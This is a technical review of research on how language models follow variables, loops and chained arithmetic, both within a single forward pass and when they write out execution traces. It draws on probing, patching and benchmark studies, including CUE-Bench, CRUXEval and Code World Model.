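Yu counts the first assignment as a step, so this five-step problem has four operations. All values lie between 0 and 19 and are equally common, which puts the guessing floor at 5 percent. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct received an instruction to answer immediately. The other model was a version of Mistral-7B that different researchers had trained to answer without written steps. Yu also reversed the order of the equations:

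| Steps | Qwen, in order | Qwen, reversed | Mistral, in order | Mistral, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 78.2% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 31.9% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 4.8% | 1.8% |

Mistral's accuracy falls to chance at five steps. Qwen's accuracy declines more slowly, but not at a steady rate. At a constant rate of loss, an accuracy of 99.8 percent after three steps would still be above 99 percent after five.

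Yu trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt to look for the intermediate results. In Mistral, these results became readable one after another in successive layers. The second value began to appear at about layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and at about layer 23 in four-step ones. In five-step problems, the fourth and fifth values had not appeared by the last layer, which fits the drop in accuracy.

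Even a single operation can take half of a model's layers. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3-8B one-operation problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. In all three formats, a linear probe could reliably read the answer at the final token only from about layer 16 of 32. If a model performed operations one after another at that token, it could fit few more into the remaining layers.

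In Qwen, the probes found the starting value and the answer but hardly any of the values in between. Yu concluded that the model may rely on experience instead of reasoning step by step. This goes further than the evidence, because the intermediate values could be at earlier tokens, as in the toy model that Wu and colleagues studied, where each value sat on its own line. Qwen could also add up the changes first. In the example, +3, −7, +9 and −4 add up to +1, and adding that to the starting value of 6 gives the answer, 7, without the intermediate values 9, 2 and 11.

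In the reversed problems, a model reads `A = B - 4` first and can't work out any value until it reaches `E = 6` at the end, though it could still add up the changes on the way. Reversing the order cut Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems from 65.2 to 14.9 percent, which suggests that in the normal order it uses values it works out while reading.

### Arithmetic steps and nested calls

The most detailed measurements for Python programs come from Chen and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on CUE-Bench. They count a program as Resolved if the right answer reaches Readiness and the model then outputs it.

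Going from two to four arithmetic steps reduces the share of Resolved programs from 42.6 to 12.6 percent. Chen and colleagues find that the model still forms the answer about as often but loses it more often afterward, with Overprocessed programs rising from 25.4 to 47.5 percent. Going from one to three levels of function calls reduces the Resolved share from 61.1 to 2.5 percent. They trace this decline to the model failing more often to bring the answer into a usable form, with Unresolved programs rising from 19.1 to 57.4 percent. In both families, the first layer at which a probe can read the answer stays about the same regardless of difficulty.

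Dividing the Resolved share by the share that reached Readiness gives a more complicated picture:

| Programs | Reached Readiness | Resolved | Resolved, as a share of those that reached Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arithmetic steps | 68% | 42.6% | 63% |
| Four arithmetic steps | 60% | 12.6% | 21% |
| Call depth 1 | about 79% | 61.1% | 77% |
| Call depth 3 | about 40% | 2.5% | 6% |

The arithmetic rows support Chen and colleagues' account. At call depth 3, however, the model also loses the answer in nearly all of the 40 percent of programs that reached Readiness. If it kept those answers as often as at depth 1, about 31 percent of the programs would be Resolved instead of 2.5 percent. Deeper calls therefore seem to cause both failures to reach Readiness and losses afterward. It is also possible that many of the 40 percent reached Readiness by luck, since a program counts if the probe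 and the stripped prompt are both right at any one layer. In those cases, the model would have had no real answer to lose.

We can also estimate the middle of each curve from the published averages. Across all three levels, 26.2 percent of the arithmetic programs and 27.7 percent of the function-call programs are Resolved, which implies about 23 percent at three arithmetic steps and about 20 percent at call depth 2. With each added arithmetic step, the Resolved share falls to a little over half its previous value, a roughly constant rate. The decline speeds up with function calls, where the share falls to about a third of its previous value at depth 2 and only about an eighth at depth 3.

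Accuracy can fall below the 10 percent expected from guessing evenly among ten digits, because the model can output something other than a digit or make a systematic mistake, such as returning the result of an inner function. At call depth 3, the model gets only about 5 percent of programs right, even counting those it answers correctly without reaching Readiness.

Calls alone don't appear to be the problem. In Value Tracking, where programs pass a value along unchanged, 70.8 percent of programs are Resolved, with only a moderate decline as depth increases. In Function Call programs, the functions also operate on the value. In a three-level example from Chen and colleagues, the innermost function picks one of two operations, and each of the others adds 1. Each added level therefore brings another operation and more text along with the call.

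Larger models do better, mainly because they leave fewer programs Unresolved. The Overprocessed share remains substantial across Qwen2.5-Coder models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, even at the largest size. Additional training on code helps most with loops and function calls.

### One loop body for every iteration

In straight-line code, each update has its own tokens, where the model can represent the value after that update. A loop has only one body, however many times it runs. This program follows the pattern of the two-variable loops in CUE-Bench:

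```
def go(n, s, t):
    for i in range(n):
        s, t = t, s + 1
    return s
res = go(4, 2, 6)
```

The matched unrolled version sets `s = 2` and `t = 6` inside the function and contains the line `s, t = t, s + 1` four times. In both versions, (`s`, `t`) goes from (2, 6) to (6, 3), (3, 7), (7, 4) and (4, 8), so the result is 4. In the unrolled version, a model can represent (6, 3) at the end of the first update and (3, 7) at the end of the second. In the loop version, the values of `n`, `s` and `t` appear only in the call `go(4, 2, 6)`, which comes after the loop body. The model can't start calculating until it reaches that call, so it has to represent everything it calculates in the few tokens from there to the end of the question.

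The code also has no token for each value of the counter `i`. A model could run the iterations in successive groups of layers, with depth serving as the counter, so `i` would have its third value after the third group. The model would also have to stop after `n` iterations and carry the result unchanged through the remaining layers.

It could avoid counting by using a closed form, a formula that gives the result directly. Two iterations of this loop turn (`s`, `t`) into (`s + 1`, `t + 1`), so the result is:

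```
n even:  s + n/2
n odd:   t + (n - 1)/2
```

For `go(4, 2, 6)`, the formula gives 2 + 4/2 = 4. A loop that adds a fixed number `c` in every iteration has an even simpler formula, the starting value plus `n * c`. A model can also merge iterations, as it can merge the lines of straight-line code, and merging is easier in a loop like this because every iteration applies the same update. Two iterations add 1 to each variable, so four add 2.

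A model may also answer a loop correctly by recognising a familiar algorithm and producing its usual result. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025), in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, found signs of this when they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B to simulate sorting programs. The models often gave the right result for classic algorithms such as insertion sort. On less common ones, they could fail on short lists even when they traced the expected steps. The models could write out their reasoning, so the result doesn't measure a single forward pass.

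### Loops against unrolled code

We might expect the unrolled version to be easier, since it gives the model more positions to work with. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Outcome | Loop | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Overprocessed | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| Misresolved | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| Unresolved | 23.8% | 34.9% |

A probe first finds the answer at similar layers in a loop and its unrolled version. Most of the gap between the two arises at Readiness, which 67 percent of the loops reach but only 55 percent of the unrolled programs do. Among programs that reach it, the model keeps the right answer in 53 percent of the loops and 51 percent of the unrolled programs. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which unrolling loops reduced accuracy more than any other meaning-preserving rewrite.

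The gap is largest when each iteration updates two variables, as in the example above. Chen and colleagues examined 107 such pairs layer by layer. The two versions looked alike through layer 21. From layer 22 on, the model's score for the correct digit was higher in the loop version, by 2.76 at layer 26.

Over layers 22 to 27, the MLPs added 1.34 to the loop's advantage and attention subtracted 0.97. The net gain of 0.37 is far smaller than the peak difference of 2.76. The last layer may cancel much of the advantage, or the contributions may be on a different scale from the scores, so these numbers don't fully explain the gap.

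A transplant provides a more direct test. Chen and colleagues took 70 pairs in which the model got the unrolled version wrong. They copied MLP or attention outputs from the loop version into the run on the unrolled one:

| Copied into the unrolled run | Gap in the right digit's score closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 (18.6%) |
| MLP output at layer 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
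| Attention output at layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26 from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

The transplant closed most of the gap but corrected few answers. One reason may be that matching the loop version helps only if the model solves that version, and it gets many loops wrong. The right digit's score can also rise without becoming the highest.

The unrelated program is a control only for layer 26, so the fair comparison is 59.8 percent of the gap against 29.5 percent, and one corrected answer against none. To judge the 13 corrections, we would need the same control for layers 25 and 26 together. Both programs in a pair also have the same answer, and these layers are close to the output, so the transplant may simply copy the finished answer. The result is good evidence that late MLPs write the answer more strongly in the loop version, but it doesn't explain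 why.

The way the pairs are written suggests two explanations. In the loop version, the call right before the question contains the number of iterations and both starting values, so a model with a closed-form formula only has to insert three nearby numbers. In the unrolled version, the model has to count identical lines to use the same formula, and the starting values are further away, at the top of the function. Researchers could separate these explanations by moving the starting values into the loop version's function, or by passing them as arguments to the unrolled one.

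Chen and colleagues limit their explanation to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and loops that update two variables. The loops run two to four times, so there are few points for a curve and few cases for a model to memorise.

### Probes for counters and counts

No one appears to have published a direct probe for a loop counter in a pretrained model. Chen and colleagues probed only for the final answer, so their results don't show whether the model went through the iterations. Probing for the value after each iteration could show this. If the model iterates, those values should become readable one after another in deeper layers, but if it uses a closed-form formula, only the last value should appear.

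The example loop would be a poor choice for this test because, after two iterations, `s` is its starting value plus 1, which a linear probe can calculate itself. An update such as `s, t = t, s * t % 10` would make that harder.

The nearest related work is on counting. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were evenly split among 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models usually answered 1 regardless of the word. Datta and colleagues nevertheless found information about the count in early and middle layers, and their patching experiments indicated that MLPs in the last two layers suppress the correct count. Venkatesh found a similar late-layer error when Llama-3.2-1B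 counted repeated words.

This letter-counting study trained and tested its probes on different words, so they couldn't succeed by memorising words. The probes may still have done some of the counting. The letter count of a multi-token word is the sum of its tokens' letter counts, and a linear probe can add these if the hidden state contains each one.

Counting letters also differs from tracking a loop. A model can count all the letters at once, because finding one `p` in "apple" doesn't depend on finding the other. In a loop, each iteration may need the result of the previous one. So although the letter-counting results support the finding that late layers can override a correct value, they don't show whether models count iterations.

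### Larger models without written reasoning

Tests of frontier models measure outputs and do not probe hidden states. They therefore don't show whether a model reached a correct answer by going step by step, merging the steps or using a shortcut, or whether it formed the right value and lost it before giving a wrong answer.

A model barred from writing out its reasoning can still use more than one forward pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) uses answer limits such as 32 tokens as a stand-in for a single pass, but notes that each generated token takes its own pass. CRUXEval-O, a benchmark in which models predict what short Python functions return, has the same problem because its answers can be several tokens long. When Chen and colleagues ran 200 of its problems with direct answers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 50.5 percent and the 14-billion-parameter version solved 54.0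 percent.

Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps models can do before giving an answer. The prompt assigns a number to each word in a list, then names some of the words, and the model has to add their numbers. When answering directly, none of Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle more than six words at 80 percent accuracy. If accuracy fell by the same proportion at each step, 80 percent at six steps would mean about 96 percent per step. Sinha and colleagues point out that the task doesn't strictly require working in sequence. A model can look up all the numbers at once and add them in groups, so the six-word limit doesn't show how many dependent steps a model can do.

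Arithmetic expressions can force longer sequences. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, generated problems in Python syntax with five to seven operations, such as:

```
(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))
```

The innermost product is −805. Dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1901. The first bracket is 133, so the result is 2034. Five of the expression's six operations form a chain in which each needs the previous result.

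Greenblatt told the models to give only the number. Some prompts contained the problem once and others ten times:

| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |

If we treat each problem as six operations with the same chance of error, Opus 4.5 gets about 88 percent of the operations right with one copy and 92 percent with ten. These figures are averages, because division is harder than adding small numbers and the problems differ in how many operations depend on each other.

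Repeating the problem improved results without adding layers, which still limit the longest chain of computation in one forward pass. With one copy, these models must therefore have been limited by something besides depth. Tokens in the second copy can attend to the complete problem in the first, so the model has more positions where it can work on different parts at the same time. Counting from 1 to 100 after the problem, which adds no information, raised Opus 4.5 to 58.7 percent but lowered Gemini 3 Pro to 31.8 percent. Greenblatt leaves open whether the benefit extends beyond arithmetic.

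In a second set of tests, Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions that link facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the number of representatives Colorado has in the US House. This takes two hops. With filler after the question, the models answered correctly at these rates:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
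| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4 reached 9.7 percent on two hops and 3.9 percent on three in its best setting. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google provides no way to turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as incorrect, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

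The limit rises when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each hop and repeated the problem and the tables. The model then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. Much of the difficulty in the original questions therefore seems to come from recalling facts from the weights partway through a forward pass. The version with tables is closer to following variables through a program, where every assignment is in the text.

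One more dependent step can sharply reduce accuracy. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as the ages at which two people died, but only 7.3 percent of the time when it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0 to 36.0 percent. The two sets of questions drew on slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain such large drops. These models date from 2025, and the improvement since GPT-4 suggests that newer ones may do better.

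Even so, the number of hops in a question isn't necessarily the number of steps a model takes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, moved hidden states from questions of up to four hops into a neutral prompt to see which names the model could decode. They used questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B answered correctly. If the models followed the hops in order, the intermediate names should have appeared in earlier layers than the answer. At the last token of four-hop questions in Llama3-8B, the order was reversed:

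| Name | Average first layer where it was decodable |
|---|---|
| After the first hop | 19.4 |
| After the second hop | 13.2 |
| After the third hop | 6.1 |
| Answer | 4.2 |

Decoding from early layers is noisy, and Liu and colleagues also ran versions that filtered out doubtful matches. The accuracy results are consistent with the decoding results. When Llama3-8B knew every fact a question required, it correctly answered 59 percent of two-hop questions and 41 percent of both three-hop and four-hop questions. If accuracy fell steadily with each hop, it would have been lower for four hops than for three. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls likely answers early, from associations with the wording of the question, and selects among them later. Familiar names make this possible. Programs with randomly chosen numbers offer fewer such associations, so they are a better test of whether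 a model carries out the steps.

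## How execution written out in text differs

A model that answers immediately has to fit every dependent step into one forward pass. When it writes out the execution, each intermediate value re-enters at the first layer as a token, so the next step can use the network's full depth again.

### One program, traced both ways

```
x = 2
x = x + 3
x = x * 2
x = x - 1
```

A three-layer model that gathers the lines in its first layer and then carries out one update per layer can't reach the 9 in a single forward pass. It can if it writes the values out (counting each number as one token):

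| Forward pass | Latest value in the text | Update | Layers used | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | add 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | double | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | subtract 1 | 2 | 9 |

A program of 100 such lines would take 99 passes but no additional layers.

Writing a value also commits the model to one answer. A hidden state may give 5 a higher probability than 6, but the written token is simply 5. A correct token gives the next step an exact value to start from, but later steps build on the mistake if the token is wrong. The model doesn't have to rely on what it wrote, however, because later tokens can still use attention to read the hidden states over the original program.

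In theory, writing out steps removes the limit that fixed depth imposes. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) cites a proof by Zhiyuan Li and others that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit can solve, if it can write more steps than the circuit has gates. As with the proofs about single passes, training may not find suitable weights.

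### When a value becomes readable

In the later version of their study, Kudo and colleagues found that probes could read a value only a few tokens before the model wrote it. For `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?`, Qwen2.5-7B first restates both equations, then writes `B = 5`, `A = 1 + B`, `A = 1 + 5` and `A = 6`. A high score just before the 5 is expected, because the last layer has to contain the next token in a readable form. The low scores further back are more informative, because the model had already read everything it needed to compute `2 + 3`. It apparently didn't compute the sum until it was about to write the result, although the probes may have missed a value that was already there.

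In the earlier version, probes could read `A` sooner. In six of nine models, they could read it while the model was restating `A = 1 + B`, two equations before the result. Probe leakage could explain this too, because the 5 had already been written and could be added.

### What forced decoding blocks

Kudo and colleagues tested what the answer depends on by combining activation patching with forced decoding, in which the researcher supplies each next token instead of letting the model choose it. In the later version, with the text fixed this way, the answer depended mainly on the most recently written steps and hardly at all on the problem text. Once a value was in the text, the model reused it instead of recomputing it from the equations.

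This doesn't mean that the problem text is unimportant. In an ordinary run, the problem affects the written steps, and the written steps affect the answer. Forced decoding cuts the first of these links, so a patch to the problem can change the answer only by a direct route. The earlier version shows how much this matters, because it includes the same patch with and without forced decoding. The researchers patched Qwen2.5-7B from layer 12 upward on 2,000 problems, using states from a copy of the problem with a different last digit in the equation for `B`:

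| Patched part of the problem | Written steps | Answer follows the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Last two tokens of the equation for `B` | the model writes them | 100% |
| Last two tokens of the equation for `B` | original steps forced | 0% |
| The question, `A = ?` | the model writes them | 0% |

The first two rows show that these hidden states affect the answer entirely through the text. When the text and the patched states disagreed, the model's answer followed the text every time. The two agree in ordinary runs, so the experiment does not rule out a contribution from the hidden states over the problem in those runs.

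Kudo and colleagues originally took the first row as evidence that the model had already worked out `B` while reading. But the model begins its written steps by copying the equations. The patch covered the token of the changed digit, so it may have made the model copy `B = 2 + 3` where the problem said `B = 2 + 4`. The remaining steps would follow from the copied text, even if no hidden state had ever contained the sum. Checking which equation the patched model wrote would distinguish the two explanations.

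### Written values as program variables

Zhu and colleagues tested the use of written values without fixing the later text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to write out two kinds of calculation: long multiplication, and finding the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum. In the grid task, the model writes a running total for each cell:

```
total(cell) = max(total above, total to the left) + number in cell
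```

Each total depends on earlier ones. The researchers replaced one number in the model's written work, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted a success if the final answer matched what a program would calculate from the altered number. For example, when they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451.

The interventions succeeded less often in multiplication than in the grid task, mostly because the model took shortcuts. When it multiplied 7967 by 1000, it copied 7967 and ignored the altered carry, since multiplying by 1 requires no calculation. The model therefore writes some values it doesn't use, so a correct trace alone doesn't prove that each line contributed to the answer.

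The wording around the numbers had little effect on accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "carry" and "digit" from the multiplication traces and trained on what was left, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. They then replaced each group of written digits with a single vector that encoded it. This barely changed accuracy on multiplication but lowered it by 9 percentage points on four-by-five grids, where the vectors had to encode larger numbers.

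A model can still fail when it has to do too much calculation between two stored values. In a five-by-five grid, Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring totals so that the model stored a three-by-three table. Each new entry could then take three rounds of comparing and adding instead of one. Accuracy held up for totals of one or two digits but fell to nearly zero for larger ones. Writing down a value thus resets the depth limit, but the limit still applies to the calculation between one stored value and the next.

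### Reasoning in vectors

A model can also send a result back to its first layer as a vector instead of text. CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation) trains a model to produce a fixed number of vectors before it answers, with each one fed back as an input. The same model serves as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it learns to write every intermediate value. As the student, it learns to give the right answer after the vectors and to match the teacher's hidden state just before the answer.

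Liang and Pan trained CODI models to multiply a running value by a new input and add 1, modulo 50. With two or three updates, the intermediate values appeared in the vectors. With four or more, only the last one or two values did, even in problems with 31 updates. Using anywhere from 1 to 20 vectors did not lengthen the chain. The student's training does not require each vector to hold the next value, whereas training on a written trace provides a target for every step.

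Liang and Pan explain the pattern by how much of the past the answer depends on. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 has only five possible results (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so the model needs only the earlier value's remainder after division by 5. Of the 49 nonzero inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information like this. On average, fewer than one update follows the last such loss, so a rough summary of the past and the latest inputs are often enough. With a prime modulus such as 41, no update loses information. Accuracy fell sharply in that case, and no late intermediate value could be read from the vectors of the longer problems. The same contrast appeared between arbitrary lookup tables that merged states and those that kept every state distinct.

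Their two-update model also shows why it is hard to tell which vectors matter. Probes could read the intermediate value at all six vectors. The researchers changed an input that the value depends on, then restored the original hidden state at one position. Restoring it at the marker that opens the sequence of vectors recovered every answer. Restoring it at the first vector recovered about 80 percent, and from the third vector onward it recovered none. When they instead let the answer attend to only one of these positions, any of the first four vectors was enough to preserve most of the accuracy. The model holds several copies of the value. Restoring an early copy also corrects the copies computed from it, but restoring a late copy leaves the earlier ones wrong.

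### What to write down

A model that writes out a program's execution needs a format for its trace. The usual scratchpad lists all local variables after each line. A shorter version lists only the variables that changed. In a third format, the model receives the program and one current state, writes the next state, and continues from that state without the history. If `a` is 2, `c` is 7 and the next line is `b = a + 3`, the model writes:

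| Format | New text | Earlier states |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | `a = 2, b = 5, c = 7` | stay in view |
| Changed variables only | `b = 5` | stay in view |
| Single updated state | `a = 2, b = 5, c = 7` | dropped |

The third format has to include details that the history would otherwise supply. In `for c in ('a', 'b', 'a')`, a state with `c = 'a'` doesn't show whether the loop is on its first or third iteration, so the state has to include an iteration count.

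Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on each format and on direct answers. They tested them on CRUXEval and on functions with nested loops from MBPP, a set of Python exercises. The line counts are averages over the programs that each version got right:

| Format | CRUXEval | Lines | MBPP | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
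| Direct answer | 49.3% | none | 47.3% | none |
| All variables | 78.7% | 10.8 | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| Changed variables only | 79.7% | 11.8 | 77.4% | 73.9 |
| Single updated state | 73.3% | 8.3 | 73.1% | 73.8 |

All three formats beat direct answers by a wide margin, but the differences between formats are less certain. The MBPP percentages are consistent with a set of 93 functions, so the gap between 77.4 and 73.1 percent is four functions. A version that solves longer programs has a higher average line count, so a higher count doesn't mean that its format takes more lines for the same program.

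Accuracy on individual states would give a different ranking. The single-state version predicted 96.3 percent of next states correctly on CRUXEval, compared with 86.4 percent for the version that lists all variables. If the single-state version's errors were independent, 73 percent of programs would still be correct after 8.3 lines, which matches the measured figure. The same calculation for the all-variables version gives 21 percent after 10.8 lines, far below the measured 78.7 percent. Its errors must therefore cluster in a few programs, probably because one wrong state in a running history makes the following ones wrong too.

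Armengol-Estapé and colleagues attribute most of the single-state version's deficit on CRUXEval to difficulty with strings. In a loop over the characters of a string, this version has to count to the right character again in every iteration, while a model with access to its history can continue from the previous character.

On long runs, dropping the history is an advantage. The researchers tested nine inputs each on a function that counts the steps of a Collatz sequence (halve even numbers, triple odd ones and add 1, until reaching 1) and on a four-bit binary counter:

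| Format | Collatz, correct | Counter, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All variables | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Changed variables only | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Single updated state | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The longest correct run of the counter took 14,055 consecutive predictions. A full history of that run would not fit in these models' 8,192-token context window. The counter is also an easy case, because its four bits have only 16 settings and the same updates recur throughout. To have an even chance of completing a run this long, a model needs about 99.995 percent accuracy per step, well above the 96.3 percent on CRUXEval.

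Another version could skip ahead by up to ten lines, choosing the jump it was most confident in. On CRUXEval it wrote only 2.9 states per solved program, but its accuracy fell to 60.8 percent. On the Collatz function it still solved eight of nine inputs, averaging 106 predictions instead of 271, but on the counter it solved one. To jump several lines, the model must do the skipped steps internally, as with Zhu and colleagues' merged totals.

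### Models trained on traces

Several groups have trained larger models to write traces. One of these, Code World Model (CWM), has 32 billion parameters and was trained on traces of more than 120 million functions, as well as software repositories and 262,000 solutions to programming contests. In its traces, two dots replace any value that hasn't changed.

CWM has to go through a program line by line, while the neural debugger of Beck and colleagues can skip ahead. It receives a command such as "step over this call", "go to the end of this function" or "stop at this line", and writes the state that a real debugger would show there. A version with 32 billion parameters predicted the next state correctly more than 90 percent of the time for each of the main commands. A jump takes the same amount of text whether it skips one line or a thousand, so long jumps have the same limits as answering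 directly. The debugger also learned to run backwards, inferring a function's inputs from its result, though it can only propose plausible inputs because many can produce the same result.

Traces can also be written as ordinary sentences. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, had a language model turn recorded traces into explanations and discarded the explanations that ended in the wrong output. An explanation can use one sentence to summarise a loop that reverses a string, instead of listing each iteration. Adding these explanations to the training data raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on CRUXEval output prediction from 48.5 to 75.5 percent, and the 3-billion-parameter version's from 37.5 to 68.0 percent.

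| Model | Parameters | CRUXEval output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neural debugger, trained from scratch | 1.8 billion | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 with explained traces | 7 billion | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1, changed variables only | 8 billion | 79.7% |
| Neural debugger, fine-tuned | 32 billion | 83.2% |
| CWM | 32 billion | 85.0% |

The models differ in size, starting point and training data, so the table doesn't rank the formats.

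Maimon and colleagues also used simulated execution to check code. A model wrote several solutions to a contest problem, predicted what each would print on the public tests and submitted the one that seemed to pass the most. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 5.5 percentage points without running any code. Further training on both output prediction and problem solving raised CWM's accuracy at predicting the output of its own contest solutions from 57.7 to 80.2 percent on one test set. Training on output prediction alone raised it to 85.0 percent.

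### Where written execution fails

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined CWM's errors on CRUXEval and on HumanEval, another set of short Python functions. On HumanEval, 4.1 percent of traces hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens before finishing, and 4.5 percent ended in a wrong answer. Of the CRUXEval failures not caused by the token limit, 73 percent involved strings, although only 46 percent of the outputs were strings.

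To isolate the effect of strings, Rahmani nested simple functions inside each other. With five levels of functions on numbers, lists, sets and other types, CWM got all 70 programs right. With functions on strings, accuracy fell steeply:

| Nested string functions | Accuracy | Expected from single-function accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

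The last column is calculated by assuming that errors are independent and occur at the rate for single functions, which CWM got right 95.3 percent of the time. The measured decline is much steeper, so something about the nested strings must make each operation harder.

Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when `a-.-.b` is tokenized, so a model asked to split the string at the separator can't find it by matching tokens. This is plausible, but nested functions also produce longer and stranger strings than single functions do, which could also explain the result. Testing a model that reads one character at a time would help distinguish the two explanations.

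Rahmani rewrote the programs that CWM had failed on so that each intermediate value had its own line. This raised accuracy on CRUXEval from 85.0 to 90.4 percent, but accuracy on nested strings rose by only 3 to 5 points. Rahmani didn't rewrite the programs that CWM had gotten right, so the result doesn't show whether rewriting would make CWM fail on some of them.

Models fail on long programs for a different reason. Rahmani tested CWM on programs that rearrange five variables up to 128 times, with the full state written after every command. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands, and GPT-5 also got worse on longer programs. CWM usually correctly applied the command it wrote down, but that command could be the wrong one, such as a rearrangement that wasn't the next line of the program, and every later state was then wrong.

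When Rahmani supplied the right command at each step and CWM wrote only the states, CWM was right 90 percent of the time after 128 commands, which corresponds to about 99.9 percent accuracy per step. CWM's difficulty is therefore keeping its place in a long list of similar lines, a problem of retrieval rather than calculation. Numbering the lines in both the program and the trace would be a simple test of this.

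### Keeping the state without writing it

CWM can work from a fully written state at every step. The Python sessions of Siems and colleagues showed models less of the state, and Qwen3-0.6B did worse as print statements became rarer. Transformers with 280 million parameters, trained from scratch on full rearrangements of five variables, failed. The recurrent network DeltaNet succeeded only in a version that allowed a wider range of memory updates.

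The reason is visible in a small example. DeltaNet multiplies its memory by the matrix `I - beta * k k^T`, where `I` leaves everything unchanged, `k` is a vector of length 1 and `beta` sets the strength of the update. Suppose the memory has one slot for each of two variables, holding 2 and 7, and `k` is (1, −1) divided by the square root of 2:

| `beta` | Matrix | Memory afterward |
|---|---|---|
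| 1 | `[[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]` | 4.5 and 4.5 |
| 2 | `[[0, 1], [1, 0]]` | 7 and 2 |

The standard version limits `beta` to 1, so it can blend the two values but not swap them. The wider version allows `beta` to reach 2, where it swaps them exactly. In the trained network, the one head that mattered for tracking the variables was also the only one that consistently set `beta` to 2.

Siems and colleagues point out that readers of real code often can't see what happened. After `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, the reader doesn't know the order of the values and has to keep both possibilities in mind until a print statement reveals it. A linear update can set the weight of an excluded possibility to zero, but it can't scale the remaining weights back up so that they add to 1. If each printed value halves the total weight, about a billionth is left after 30 prints. The researchers construct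 sequences in which the total weight shrinks this way, so success on fully visible swaps may not carry over to ordinary programs. Written traces have a different difficulty with such code because they normally have to commit to one branch.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Comparisons between direct answers and written traces often change more than one thing. Kudo and colleagues kept the model and the problem format the same. Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.8 percent of the problems when answering directly, 99.5 percent with a short trace and 100 percent with a full one. But a trace still gives the model two advantages, because it adds token positions and sends results back to the first layer.

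Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can separate these advantages. Zhu and colleagues suggest that filler helps because models can store intermediate results in its hidden states. The filler text is fixed in advance, though, so nothing the model computes re-enters at the first layer. Like repeated copies of a problem, filler adds positions but not depth. A comparison on the same programs would therefore need at least these conditions:

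| Condition | Extra positions | Results re-enter at the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | no | no |
| Filler as long as the trace | yes | no |
| Trace written by the model | yes | yes |
| Commands supplied, states written by the model | yes | yes |

Rahmani used the last condition, which separates errors in calculation from errors in finding the next line. Each condition should get the same amount of fine-tuning, because a model may do badly with filler or an unfamiliar trace format only because it has had too little training on them. The programs should also have steps that are hard to merge, for instance because they branch on the current value.

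For written traces, the most useful score per step is the share of states that are correct when the previous state was correct, because it avoids counting one early mistake many times. Direct answers and filler contain no written steps to score, so their losses have to be estimated from accuracy on programs of increasing length.

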